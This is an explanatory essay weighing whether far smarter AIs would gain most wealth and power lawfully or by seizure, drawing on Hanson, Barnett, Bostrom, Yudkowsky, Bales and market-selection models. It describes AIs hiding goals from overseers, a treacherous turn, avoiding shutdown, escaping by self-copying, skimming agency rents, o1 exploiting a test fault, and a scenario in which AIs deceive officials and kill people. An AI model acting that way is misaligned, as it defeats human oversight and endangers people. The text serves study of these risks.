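# How AIs far smarter than people might come to hold most wealth and power: by lawful growth or by seizure

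## What the question asks

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to hold most of the world's wealth and power. Writers on the subject mostly have in mind AI far smarter than people, meaning a system, or a population of systems, that outperforms them at nearly every task, including strategy, research and persuasion. They disagree about how such systems would gain this position. Some picture a sudden seizure that governments notice too late to stop. Others picture AIs gradually and lawfully earning wages, buying shares, winning appointments and benefiting from new laws until they own or run nearly everything.

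If AIs are more likely to seize wealth and power, the precautions belong mostly in the laboratories and data centres where they run. If they are more likely to gain them through lawful growth, much of the decision lies with legislatures and courts, which would have to settle what an AI may own, which offices it may hold and what people will live on.

### How the dispute began

The idea of a sudden seizure comes mostly from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky argued in the 2000s that an AI able to rewrite its own program could improve extremely fast, since each gain in ability would help it find the next. Bostrom developed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, arguing that the first project to achieve such rapid improvement may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. *Superintelligence 8*, part of a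 reading group's guide to the book, sets out his takeover scenario in stages. Researchers build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself, and the AI eventually becomes the main source of its own improvement. It then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes human control, and only then acts openly.

The economist Robin Hanson took the other side in an online debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, which they later turned into a book. Hanson doubted that one small project could outgrow the rest of the world, and he expected many AIs to emerge inside an economy that already had markets and laws. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) he compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country in which to retire. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care mainly that the locals respect property, and hardly about their other values. His follow-up, *Let's Not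 Kill All The Lawyers*, added that the robots must gain power gradually, as part of society, and at each step respect the law that keeps the peace. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, made a similar argument in April 2024 in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a running series of notes. He wrote that probably no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs with goals of their own to ask for legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property.

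### Wealth and power

Holding wealth can mean owning it, with a legal title that a court would enforce, or controlling it, which means deciding what happens to it regardless of who owns it. Under current law nearly everywhere, an AI can control wealth but not own it. For example, a trading program that moves a bank's money controls assets that belong to the bank.

The reverse, owning something without controlling it, is already familiar. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives the example of a saver who owns a small share of a new firm through a pension fund. Middlemen take a cut at every link in a long chain of ownership, and the saver has no say in what the firm does. Ownership records could therefore show people holding all the world's wealth while AIs made every decision about it.

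Power is broader than wealth. It includes control over firms, public offices, weapons and the information other people act on. Money buys much of this, but a general with no savings still has power, while a rich retiree may have very little.

### Five features of a takeover

The phrase "AI takeover" conflates five features of an event: whether it is lawful, how fast it happens, whether it is violent, whether the AIs intend it, and whether people end up worse off. These features can vary independently, and much of the disagreement about takeover is between people who have different combinations in mind.

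A lawful transition is a shift of wealth and power to AIs through acts that are legal at the time, such as trade, investment, appointment and legislation. An AI coup is a sudden, unlawful seizure of control by AI systems against the will of those who govern. Some transitions would fit neither definition. AIs might gain control of an economy through ten years of embezzlement and bribery, which would be unlawful but too gradual to be a coup. A lawful transition could also be sudden, for example if a parliament voted in one afternoon to give an AI emergency powers.

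Whether a transition is violent is also a separate question from whether it is legal. AIs could carry out a coup without killing anyone by locking officials out of the networks on which government runs. Conversely, they could legally lobby for permission to discharge waste heat into the sea, and then build enough factories to boil it. Barnett's term "peaceful disempowerment" is narrower than "lawful transition" and would not cover that case. It means that people lose most of their relative influence without violence, mass theft or loss of their rights.

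The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, uses "takeover-seeking" for AIs that are actively trying to take over the world. But AIs might also end up in charge without trying to, through the combined effect of each doing the job its owner gave it.

Whether people end up worse off depends on whether loss is measured relatively, as a smaller share of the total, or absolutely, as having less than before. If the economy grows by a factor *g* while people's share of it falls from the whole to a fraction *s*, they end up with *s* × *g* times what they started with. If their share falls to 1 per cent, they are richer only if the economy has grown more than a hundredfold. This calculation assumes that money still buys the same things, but the supply of land, for example, does not grow with output.

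Scholars have talked past each other on this point. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leong (2024) shared a paper in which the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett objected in the comments that Dung's "disempowerment" covered both a world where people receive less than 1 per cent of world income but live very well and one where they are poor and oppressed for good. Dung replied that he had mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction, and granted that he could have explained the term more clearly.

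### Does AI power mean human disempowerment?

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, shows in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that AIs acquiring enormous power does not by itself mean that people would lose theirs. Bales distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. One party's illegitimate power over another always disempowers the other, but a party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and with it power-to, while her patients gain health and can do more as well.

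The usual reason for expecting AIs to seek power is the instrumental convergence thesis, which concerns power-to. It holds that things like money, energy and computing hardware help with almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals would all pursue them. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in a form strong enough to support the fear of disempowerment. Even if the thesis holds, an argument that directly infers that people will lose power because AIs gain power-to uses "power" in two different senses.

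Bales therefore asks what people might lose, and distinguishes three conditions. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power-over. He contrasts it with the authority of an honourable basketball coach, who directs the players with their consent and for their good. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. These conditions can occur separately. If people kept most of Earth's resources while AIs built a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way, people would have no say in the broad course of events but could still live well. In the terms used above, that would be a very large relative loss and perhaps no absolute loss.

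AI power could lead to these conditions in two main ways. First, AIs might want power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching the AIs off or building a competitor. This reason applies only in a middle band of ability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A less able AI cannot overpower people, and a more able one has little to gain from their work or to fear from their anger. Bales also doubts that force would always serve the AI better than trade. Second, an AI that takes enough land, energy and raw material may leave too little for people, even if it has no interest in controlling them. This can happen even if the AI's ability is outside the Goldilocks zone.

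Much then depends on how limited the AI's goals are. A stock-trading system asked to advise on one trade within the next minute needs few resources. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could use everything there is. Bales concludes that if Yudkowsky and Bostrom are right to expect radically superior AIs with unlimited goals, the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong. But he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that the AIs could take over very easily and in many ways, and that without it an AI's choice becomes much more complicated.

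### Three test cases

Suppose an AI manages an investment fund for several million savers. The fund buys controlling stakes in one firm after another, and the AI votes the shares to replace the firms' managers with AIs, because automated firms earn more. Every step is legal, since fund managers routinely vote their clients' shares. The process is bloodless and takes years, and the AI needs no aim beyond earning the return its mandate requires. AIs lawfully gain a great deal of power by controlling the firms, but they gain no ownership, because the savers own the fund and the fund owns the firms. The savers are richer, and the former managers may well be poorer.

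How complete the transition is depends on whether the savers could reverse it. If they can dismiss the AI and find people to run the firms, they have only delegated management. But if no person understands the firms any longer, the right to withdraw money only lets savers choose a different AI.

Now suppose that AIs campaign for the right to own property, to sue and to hold office, and that they persuade a legislature to grant it. This is close to what Barnett expects. The AIs openly intend this result, and the vote changes what counts as lawful afterwards. An AI that later buys a bank or becomes a minister does so under rules that AIs argued for. Because these AIs are more persuasive than people, a majority in favour is weaker evidence than usual that the legislators would still approve after thinking it over. Like the political theorist Steven Lukes, Bales notes that one can exercise power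 over people by shaping what they want and believe. He does not class this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. Unless the AIs bribed or threatened someone, or broke some other law, the vote is part of a lawful transition, but that does not settle how meaningful the legislators' consent was.

An AI that obeys the law until the day it can ignore it is harder to classify. For years it looks like an honest investor, paying its taxes, honouring its contracts and accumulating assets. Its rise is a lawful transition until it starts breaking the law, and then becomes an AI coup made possible by the wealth it acquired lawfully. In Bostrom's scenario the AI deceives people while it prepares in secret, but deceit is not essential. An AI might obey the law for years only because the consequences of breaking it would outweigh the benefits, and change course when they no longer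 do. Someone who knew only the AI's record could not tell either kind from one that would always respect the law.

Another question is when people lost their freedom in this case. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that having the ability to control others is enough for domination, whether or not anyone uses it. On that view, which Bales sets out without taking a side, the AI dominates people as soon as it could safely ignore the law, even if it never does.

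### Predicting a transfer and approving of it

Views on this question fall into four groups. Barnett and Hanson, in different versions, hold that AIs would do well within the law and have little reason to fight it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect a far smarter AI with the wrong goals to seize what it wants once it can. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that AIs could displace people step by step, without a coordinated bid for power, and still ruin them. Others expect people to keep the wealth and power, either as owners of obedient AIs or through an AI-enabled coup, in which a person or small group uses such AIs to seize power unlawfully.

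A person can accept any of these predictions without welcoming the result. In comments under Leong's post, Barnett called the world he predicts, where people have tiny income shares but high living standards, acceptable and more or less the default. Kulveit and colleagues regard a similar world, in which growth continues and people stay comfortable, as an enormous loss of human potential. They and Barnett could agree on every fact about that world and still disagree about whether to prevent it.

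Bales mostly leaves aside whether losing control would be good or bad, but he observes that the answer may depend on who loses it, since a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it. The answer may also depend on when one asks. If a large population of AIs with moral status already existed, it might be just for them to have most of the say. That would not make it desirable to create such a population, and people have yet to decide whether to do so.

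## The case that AIs would grow rich within the law

Barnett and Hanson expect AIs to gain wealth much as immigrants and new companies do, by selling what others want and saving part of the proceeds. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also expects AIs to work within existing law, if they do better inside it than outside. All three argue from incentives and don't rely on AIs being kind, so most of what they say would apply even to an AI that cared only about making paperclips.

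### Why AIs would earn rather than seize

AIs will appear in an economy that already has courts, banks, police and contracts. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson calls the most likely outcome "lawful capitalism". Firms, charities and governments supply the AIs and test them closely because they suffer when an AI misbehaves. Hanson expects change to be fast but mostly gradual, since most past innovation came as many small gains. He therefore expects the best AI in each field to have many competitors of similar ability. The worst failures he foresees in such a world resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which harm the organisation concerned but usually do not threaten everyone else.

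Unlike animals, AIs can also negotiate and sign contracts, so an AI can promise to pay rent and then pay it. People take land from deer without asking, but they couldn't bargain with deer even if they wanted to. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson remarks that people do not much like wild animals because these animals neither obey laws nor make productive partners. Patel argues that AI-run companies could in theory build a separate civilisation in the desert, but would grow much faster by leasing car factories and buying power from people.

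There would probably be many AIs with different goals, because different firms would train them for different customers. More capable systems also cost more to run, so employers would give simple jobs to cheaper ones, and the AIs in use would range from roughly human ability to far above it. Such a society could divide in ways other than AIs against people. Workers might equally side against owners, whether they were people or AIs. An AI that wanted to seize property would have to contend with other AIs that own some, unless all the AIs colluded.

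Fighting is also risky, even for the stronger side. Hanson points out that most working adults could try to kill all the retirees today and take their savings. He thinks economists would say that the threat of punishment and social disapproval is mainly what stops them, though many people would credit compassion. Those who start one round of expropriation must also fear becoming the victims of a second. Guive Assadi makes a similar argument in *The case for AI property rights*. If fear keeps the peace among people, it could also keep the peace among AIs that have no compassion. The comparison with retirees is imperfect, because workers expect to grow old and need their own savings, whereas no AI expects to become human.

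The argument also requires that AIs can earn and keep money, which current law does not let them do. Unless legislatures change the law, AIs could only control wealth that others own. Hanson thinks that freeing AIs would cost people little, because AIs are easy to copy. Competition would hold their wages close to the cost of running them, so owning an AI's labour would not be worth much. But the same reasoning makes it harder to explain how AIs would get rich, because a worker that earns only its running costs has nothing to save.

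If all these premises hold, most AIs would do better by earning than by stealing, and their share of wealth would grow for as long as they earned and saved more than people did.

Hanson has given different reasons over the years for expecting the law to last. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers's paper on superintelligence, he recommends strongly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, which older generations could use to save for later life and to pay younger ones to keep old loyalties. He argues that once such contracts are deeply embedded in legal practice, our descendants would hesitate to break them for fear of unravelling the larger order that depends on contracts. He considers this a far easier and safer route than Chalmers's ideal, in which people prove that an AI, and every AI it goes on to build, will have benign values. He accepts, though, that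 contracts might not work in every scenario.

He argues differently in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), saying that people are giving AIs human tendencies, including an attachment to markets, law and democracy, and that AIs will pass these on to the AIs they build. This is in tension with his 2009 claim that values matter little among those who share good laws. If AIs obey the law because they inherited an attachment to it, it matters a great deal whether their makers succeed in passing that attachment on.

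### Barnett's argument for a lawful path

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argues that refusing AIs a legal way to pursue their goals would make them dangerous. He expects that within roughly a decade AIs will be able to plan far ahead and act on their own, and he thinks some will have goals people do not share. At first these AIs will be too weak to take over the world, and their owners will be able to alter them or shut them down at any time, a desperate position from the AIs' point of view. They can try to escape by copying themselves to computers their owners do not control, or they can ask for rights.

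One response is AI control, a research programme that Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris advocate. It aims to stop AIs from subverting safety measures even if they want to. Barnett thinks some control is wise, but if people rely on it alone, he expects an arms race in which people watch AIs more closely and AIs get better at deceiving them. An AI that reveals an unwelcome goal risks being modified or shut down, so it has a reason to hide it. It may also have a reason to act first, even if its goal is harmless. Barnett would instead give AIs some of the rights that adults have, such as owning themselves and making contracts, much as Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose. The AIs could then state their goals openly and trade with people to achieve them.

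Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it stole or committed fraud, it could be imprisoned or deactivated, and then it couldn't acquire any paperclips. If the law lets it own property, it can work, earn money and buy paperclips, or build a factory and make them. Barnett makes an exception for AIs that value stealing for its own sake, but he considers them a small minority of possible AIs. He also thinks that letting AIs own property would do little harm if they turn out to share human goals, since they could give their wages to people.

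A critic in the comments compared this to stopping burglary by handing the burglars our money. Under any set of laws, the critic argued, some AIs will want something illegal and look for ways to get it undetected. A paperclip-making AI can make more paperclips if it owns property, but it might make more still if it also secretly starts a pandemic. The critic imagined an AI in a contract with people who manage their part badly. The AI could double its wealth if they fell ill and died, and it has a 40 per cent chance of being caught if it makes that happen. Even if being caught costs it everything it owns, its expected wealth after the crime is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times what it has now, so it commits the crime. The crime lowers its expected wealth only if the chance of being caught is above 50 per cent.

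Barnett replied that people also want different things and mostly live together in peace, and that scholars of war blame wars on failed bargaining more than on differing values. The critic answered that most people strongly want to fit in with those around them, and that we should not expect powerful AIs to share this trait.

Barnett seems right that a lawful income makes rebellion less attractive, because an AI with a fortune risks losing it as well as being shut down. But whether legal rights reduce the temptation enough depends on how often people or other AIs catch offenders. Barnett's example assumes an AI no more capable than a person, and a more capable one would be harder to catch.

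### How fast AI wealth could overtake human wealth

Suppose that AIs start with 1 per cent of all wealth, and that their wealth grows by 20 per cent a year while people's grows by 5 per cent. The ratio of AI wealth to human wealth starts at 1 to 99 and grows each year by a factor of 1.20/1.05, or about 1.14. AIs and people hold equal wealth after ln 99 ÷ ln(1.20/1.05) years, which is about 34. By then people have more than five times what they started with. The table shows how the result changes with the growth rate of AI wealth if people's wealth still grows by 5 per cent a year.

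| Growth of AI wealth per year | Years until AIs hold half | People's wealth at that point, as a multiple of the start | Years until AIs hold 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 99 | 124 | 198 |
| 20 per cent | 34 | 5.4 | 69 |
| 50 per cent | 13 | 1.9 | 26 |

The starting share matters less than one might expect. If AIs began with 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and their wealth grew by 20 per cent a year, they would need only about 34 more years to reach half.

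The growth rates matter far more, and it is not clear why AIs' wealth would keep growing faster than people's for so long. If AIs made fortunes by owning certain firms, people could buy shares in those firms too. A group's wealth grows by the return on its assets, plus what it saves from its earnings, minus what it spends from its capital. If everyone gets the same return, a lasting gap in growth rates has to come from differences in earnings or spending.

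AIs would struggle to sustain a gap of 15 percentage points in growth rates from earnings alone. Suppose total wealth starts at 100, of which AIs own 1, and their wealth grows at 20 per cent a year while people's grows at 5 per cent. When the two sides are level, each owns about 530. If every asset returns 5 per cent, AIs must then save about 80 a year from their wages to keep growing at 20 per cent. That is about one and a half times the return on all the capital in the economy, which is about 53. AIs could earn this much only if their labour produced most of the world's income and paid well above its running costs.

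A difference in spending would shift wealth to AIs more slowly. Suppose nobody has wages, everyone holds the same assets, and each year AIs spend 1 per cent of their wealth while people spend 5 per cent. AIs would then need about 111 years to go from 1 per cent of all wealth to half.

Hanson, in Quillette, says the AI share of wealth might rise because, among other reasons, AIs may be more patient, more productive and better protected from theft. He also expects AIs to collect agency rents, the extra income that managers can take when distant owners cannot see exactly what they are doing. An AI running a fund for several million savers might, for example, steer part of the profit towards itself. These rents would make AI wealth grow faster than human wealth even if people and AIs held identical shares. Hanson says the economic literature so far offers no support for the common fear that the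 rents would increase with the gap in intelligence.

People could narrow the gap by owning more of what AIs need, such as computing hardware, energy, patents and land. Hanson expects the owners of these assets to gain along with the AIs, and everyone else to fall behind. Because almost everyone today would fall behind, he suggests insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of such assets if AIs suddenly take most jobs.

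### Do markets reward better judgement?

The gap could also widen if AIs are better than people at predicting which investments will pay. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley have studied the market selection hypothesis, the idea that markets move wealth towards traders with accurate beliefs. Their work is not about AI, but it describes precisely how better forecasters could lawfully end up with all the wealth.

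*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley 2006) begins with a simple case. In each period, either event A or event B happens, and traders can buy a security for each event that pays 1 if it happens. Each trader invests a fixed fraction β of her wealth and consumes the rest. She divides her investment according to her own probabilities, so if she gives A a 60 per cent chance, she puts 60 per cent of it on A. The price of the A security then equals the average of all the traders' probabilities for A, weighted by their wealth. When A happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by β times her probability for A, divided by that price. Traders whose probability for A was higher than the price therefore gain at the expense of the others. If one trader's beliefs are closest to the truth, her share of total wealth approaches 100 per cent over time.

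To see how fast this might work, suppose A really has a 60 per cent chance and AIs know this, but people think the chance is 50 per cent. The logarithm of the ratio of AI to human wealth then rises on average by 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), which is about 0.02 per bet. Starting from 1 per cent of wealth, AIs would typically hold half after about 230 bets. That would take more than two centuries at one bet a year, but less than a year at one bet per trading day, so a small advantage in judgement matters much more if AIs can use it often.

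Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove a more general result, in which long-run survival depends only on patience and beliefs. In the simplest setting, where each period's events are independent of earlier ones, each trader has a survival index:

survival index = log β − *I*

Here β is the trader's discount factor, which is below 1 and higher for a more patient trader, and *I* measures how far her beliefs are from the truth. *I* is zero for correct beliefs and about 0.02 for the people in the example above. Any trader whose index is below the highest "vanishes", which means her consumption falls towards zero. Patience can therefore make up for inaccurate beliefs. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 that wrongly thought the chance of A was 50 per cent would still outlast a person with a discount factor of 0.96 who knew the true chance.

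The theorem assumes complete markets, where traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible event. It also assumes that traders live forever, that total output stays within fixed limits and that everyone honours every contract. Under these assumptions, a lawful transfer of wealth can make the losers poorer in absolute terms, leaving them with almost nothing to consume. This can happen even to people with a steady income for life, because they can sell that income in advance and lose the proceeds on bets that looked fair to them. Real law gives some protection, since bankruptcy limits what lenders can claim and people cannot sell themselves into servitude.

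Barnett expects AI to speed up economic growth considerably, which would violate the assumption of limited output. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) adds a term to the index for a growing economy, equal to the growth rate multiplied by a number δ. This number is higher for traders whose desire for more consumption falls more slowly as they consume more. It is 0 for a person with logarithmic utility, who values each doubling of her consumption equally, and would be close to 1 for an AI that wanted its billionth paperclip almost as much as its first.

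Suppose output grows by 20 per cent a year, δ is 0.9 for AIs and 0 for people, and both have correct beliefs and equal patience. People's share of consumption would still fall towards zero, but once AIs held nearly everything, the amount people consumed would rise by about 1.8 per cent a year. This is close to the future Barnett describes. If people had a discount factor of 0.95 and AIs had one of 0.99, people's consumption would fall by about 2.3 per cent a year. Whether people end up richer or poorer in this model can therefore depend on how much they save.

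Incomplete markets can reverse the result. Blume and Easley describe cases in which overoptimistic traders bid up asset prices so far that better-informed traders choose to save less and eventually disappear. In *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (2010), they add that selection for correct beliefs can also fail when traders' patience is correlated with their beliefs. Real markets are incomplete, so the theorem does not guarantee that better forecasters would own everything.

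The theorem also does not guarantee that those forecasters would be AIs trading for themselves. A person could hire an AI to manage her savings, and in the model she would do as well as an equally patient AI, apart from the fees. The theorem also assumes that contracts are honestly enforced, so it cannot help show that enforcement would survive once AIs held most of the wealth.

### The premises that carry the most weight

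The prediction depends most on fighting remaining costly as AIs become more capable. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson by a writer who at first doubted him and later partly agreed, sets out the worry. At first glance, a creature able to take people's property would do so whenever the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more than anything people might produce with it. As AIs improve, human work becomes less valuable by comparison, so people's protection would have to come almost entirely from the cost of stealing, for decades. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that some group of AIs found seizure worthwhile and succeeded, peace would have only about an even chance of lasting the 34 years until AIs held half of all wealth in the 20 per cent case.

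Hanson's argument also depends on AIs remaining divided. In *Prefer Law to Values* he says that people could prosper among far more capable robots if the robots apply the same law to people as to one another. AIs would then have a selfish reason to obey the law, since breaking it would endanger their own property. But a single AI, or a group that acts as one, needs no law to settle its internal disputes. A commenter under Hanson's post made this objection, arguing that such a law would have to include effective ways to stop power from centralising.

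The premise about earning is different, because if it proved false, the result would not be violence. If legislatures never let AIs own property, or if competition keeps AI wages down to what it costs to run them, the law could hold and AIs would still not become rich. The wealth they created would go to the owners of the AIs and of the resources they need.

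## The case that a far smarter AI would seize what it wants

Hanson and Barnett expect AIs to obey the law because they would lose a lot by breaking it. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think a far smarter AI could eventually break it and lose little. They argue that such an AI would probably have goals it could always advance with more resources, and that people could cause it trouble and own resources it could use. They conclude that once it could take control at little risk, it would take what it wanted instead of paying for it.

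### Goals without a stopping point

Intelligence alone would not make an AI care about people. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. But by the instrumental convergence thesis, resources help with nearly all of these goals. Even a superintelligence that only wanted to keep one button pressed, an example from Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, could use spare parts, a reliable power supply and a way to keep people off the button. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, compare predicting such an AI to playing a strong chess program, where you can predict that you will lose even though you cannot predict the program's moves.

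Some goals have a natural end, however, and many people stop working once they have enough. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky explains why he expects AIs to be different. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer, and an AI that gives up easily will not do that.

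Yudkowsky's example is a hacking exercise that OpenAI gave its model o1. The program that o1 had to break into failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found a second fault, and used it to start the program with a command that printed the secret o1 was looking for. He attributes this persistence to training that rewarded correct answers to hard questions. The episode is decent evidence that such training produces persistence within a task, but o1 showed no sign of pursuing any goal after the task was over.

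Yudkowsky also argues, more technically, that an AI content with a "good enough" result might still build a second AI that never stops seeking more, because that is one way to get a good enough result. He adds that if training gives an AI a hundred different wants and even one of them has no limit, the AI will always have some use for more energy.

### Why people would be in the way

Yudkowsky rejects the common reply that the solar system is so big that AIs would have no reason to bother with Earth. He calculates that Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. His wealth means he could, but it is little evidence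 that he wants to. Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could buy the sunlight with their work, since comparative advantage does not guarantee that their work is worth more than the sunlight.

This is a good answer to the claim that the size of the solar system would protect people from AIs that care nothing for them. But it also means that an AI would spare people if it cared about them even very slightly. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. So the disagreement is about whether developers can make an AI care at all, and he thinks they cannot with current methods.

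As Bales notes, an AI might also want power over people to stop them from switching it off or building a competitor. So even an AI with no use for people's property might want to control their laboratories.

The remaining premise is that an AI could take control at low risk. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, which supplements their 2025 book. They think one AI could plausibly make a breakthrough and dominate all its potential competitors, though they call this hard to predict. If there were several AIs instead, the AIs might build a joint successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or respect one another's property but not people's.

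### A mathematical version

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned part of this reasoning into a model. It divides the universe into regions, one of which could be where people live. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions require particular resources, and actions can use resources up or produce new ones. Resources can include technology as well as matter and energy. The agent cares only about the final state of each region, *s*, and its total score is a sum:

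U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if that region gets the same score whatever happens there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent will often take resources from such a region if it offers a "cheap lunch", meaning a series of actions that replaces whatever resources it needs and produces some new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build but later return more. If the agent can fit a cheap lunch into one of its best plans, at least one best plan takes something from the region. If the new resources would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes something from the region.

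A little concern for the region does not change this. Let Δ be the gap between the agent's highest and lowest possible scores for the region. Let *u* be the best score it can reach elsewhere without the region's resources, and *v* a score it can reach elsewhere with them. Every best plan takes resources from the region if

v > u + Δ

Suppose an AI can score 100 elsewhere without Earth's resources and 110 with them. It takes the resources if ruining Earth would lower its score by at most 5 points, but if the loss could be 20 points, the theorem does not determine what it does.

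They also give a toy example in which each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, then spend that energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible but gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives the human region no weight, it burns every bit there, or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere. If it gives the region some weight, it burns the bits or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one 0. People who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose it in either case.

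In this model, an agent reliably leaves the region where people live alone only if it values the region as it is, or if stripping it would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that stripping Earth would use more than it yields, because each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Having more energy available elsewhere would not protect Earth, since the agent could use both. The agent would trade with people only while it gained more from trade than from force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is reasonable to expect only if the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

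The result depends mainly on the assumption that seizing resources gains the agent more than it uses up. If taking people's land started a war that used up more resources than the land provided, the theorems would not apply. The model therefore cannot settle the dispute with Hanson, who doubts that assumption. The agent in the model also knows what its actions will lead to, so it never has to weigh the risk of failing. And because only the final state counts, lying or killing along the way does not count against a plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could calculate a perfect plan, and that their model deals only crudely with other powerful agents.

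In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues considered all the ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the states it could reach, and proved that in most cases the agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. Since shutdown leaves it with no options, most shufflings favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. By the same method, most shufflings would then favour entering the network. A sensible agent would presumably see that all these states are much alike and treat them as one. In that case, we can learn little from counting states about whether the agent would avoid shutdown.

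In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also uses decision theory to assess the claim that power helps with most goals. He finds at least some truth in the claim but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction.

### Lawful conduct before a seizure

A new AI would probably be too weak to take over, and until that changed, Hanson's reasons for obeying the law would apply to it whatever its goals. In the scenario Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates better as it becomes smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons for this. An AI gets more from trade than from force until it reaches some level of ability, after which it gets more from force. It also needs to seem friendly so that its operators don't shut it down or change its goals, until it is strong enough to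 resist them.

Lawful conduct would also make a later seizure easier. An AI that handles a bank's payments well will get more to handle. It can spend what it earns on computing hardware and lobbying. A job in a defence ministry would give it access that few hackers ever get.

Bostrom thinks past experience would mislead people about this danger. A weak AI usually becomes safer as it gets smarter, because it makes fewer mistakes. Developers would therefore have years of evidence that smarter AIs are safer, but that stops being true once an AI is smart enough to hide its intentions.

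*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, tells a dated story of this kind about a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its fictional AIs. In September 2027, OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any person and has goals its makers did not intend. Evidence of this leaks in October, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one of the two endings, the committee keeps using it for fear of losing a race with China, and by the end of the year Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals.

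In 2028 Agent-5 wins officials' trust, spreads through government and the economy, and helps build robot factories in special economic zones. In 2029 it secretly strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart that political leaders take for a peace treaty. In 2030, once they have enough robots to do without people, the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee slows development and people keep control of their AIs. Apart from the deception in the laboratory, Agent-5 gains most of its power with official permission. The scenario makes the treacherous turn easier to picture, but its detail is not evidence that the steps are likely.

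A long clean record would do little to rule out such a plan. Suppose someone thinks an AI is equally likely to be sincere about respecting the law or to be waiting for a chance to break it. A sincere AI has, say, a 99 per cent chance of obeying the law for ten years, and a waiting one has a 95 per cent chance. After ten clean years, the probability that the AI is sincere has risen only from 50 per cent to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.95), or about 51 per cent. The record is much better evidence against a rash AI. An AI with a 20 per cent chance of breaking the law each year would have only about an 11 per cent chance of obeying it for ten years.

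By the same reasoning, good behaviour is not a sign that an AI is plotting, so anyone who suspects a plot needs other grounds, such as what the AI's training rewarded. Good behaviour would be stronger evidence against a plot if the AI had several times known that it could seize power and had not done so. But people would be reluctant to give it such chances, and it might have turned them down only because it expected a better one.

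### When would an attempt be worth it?

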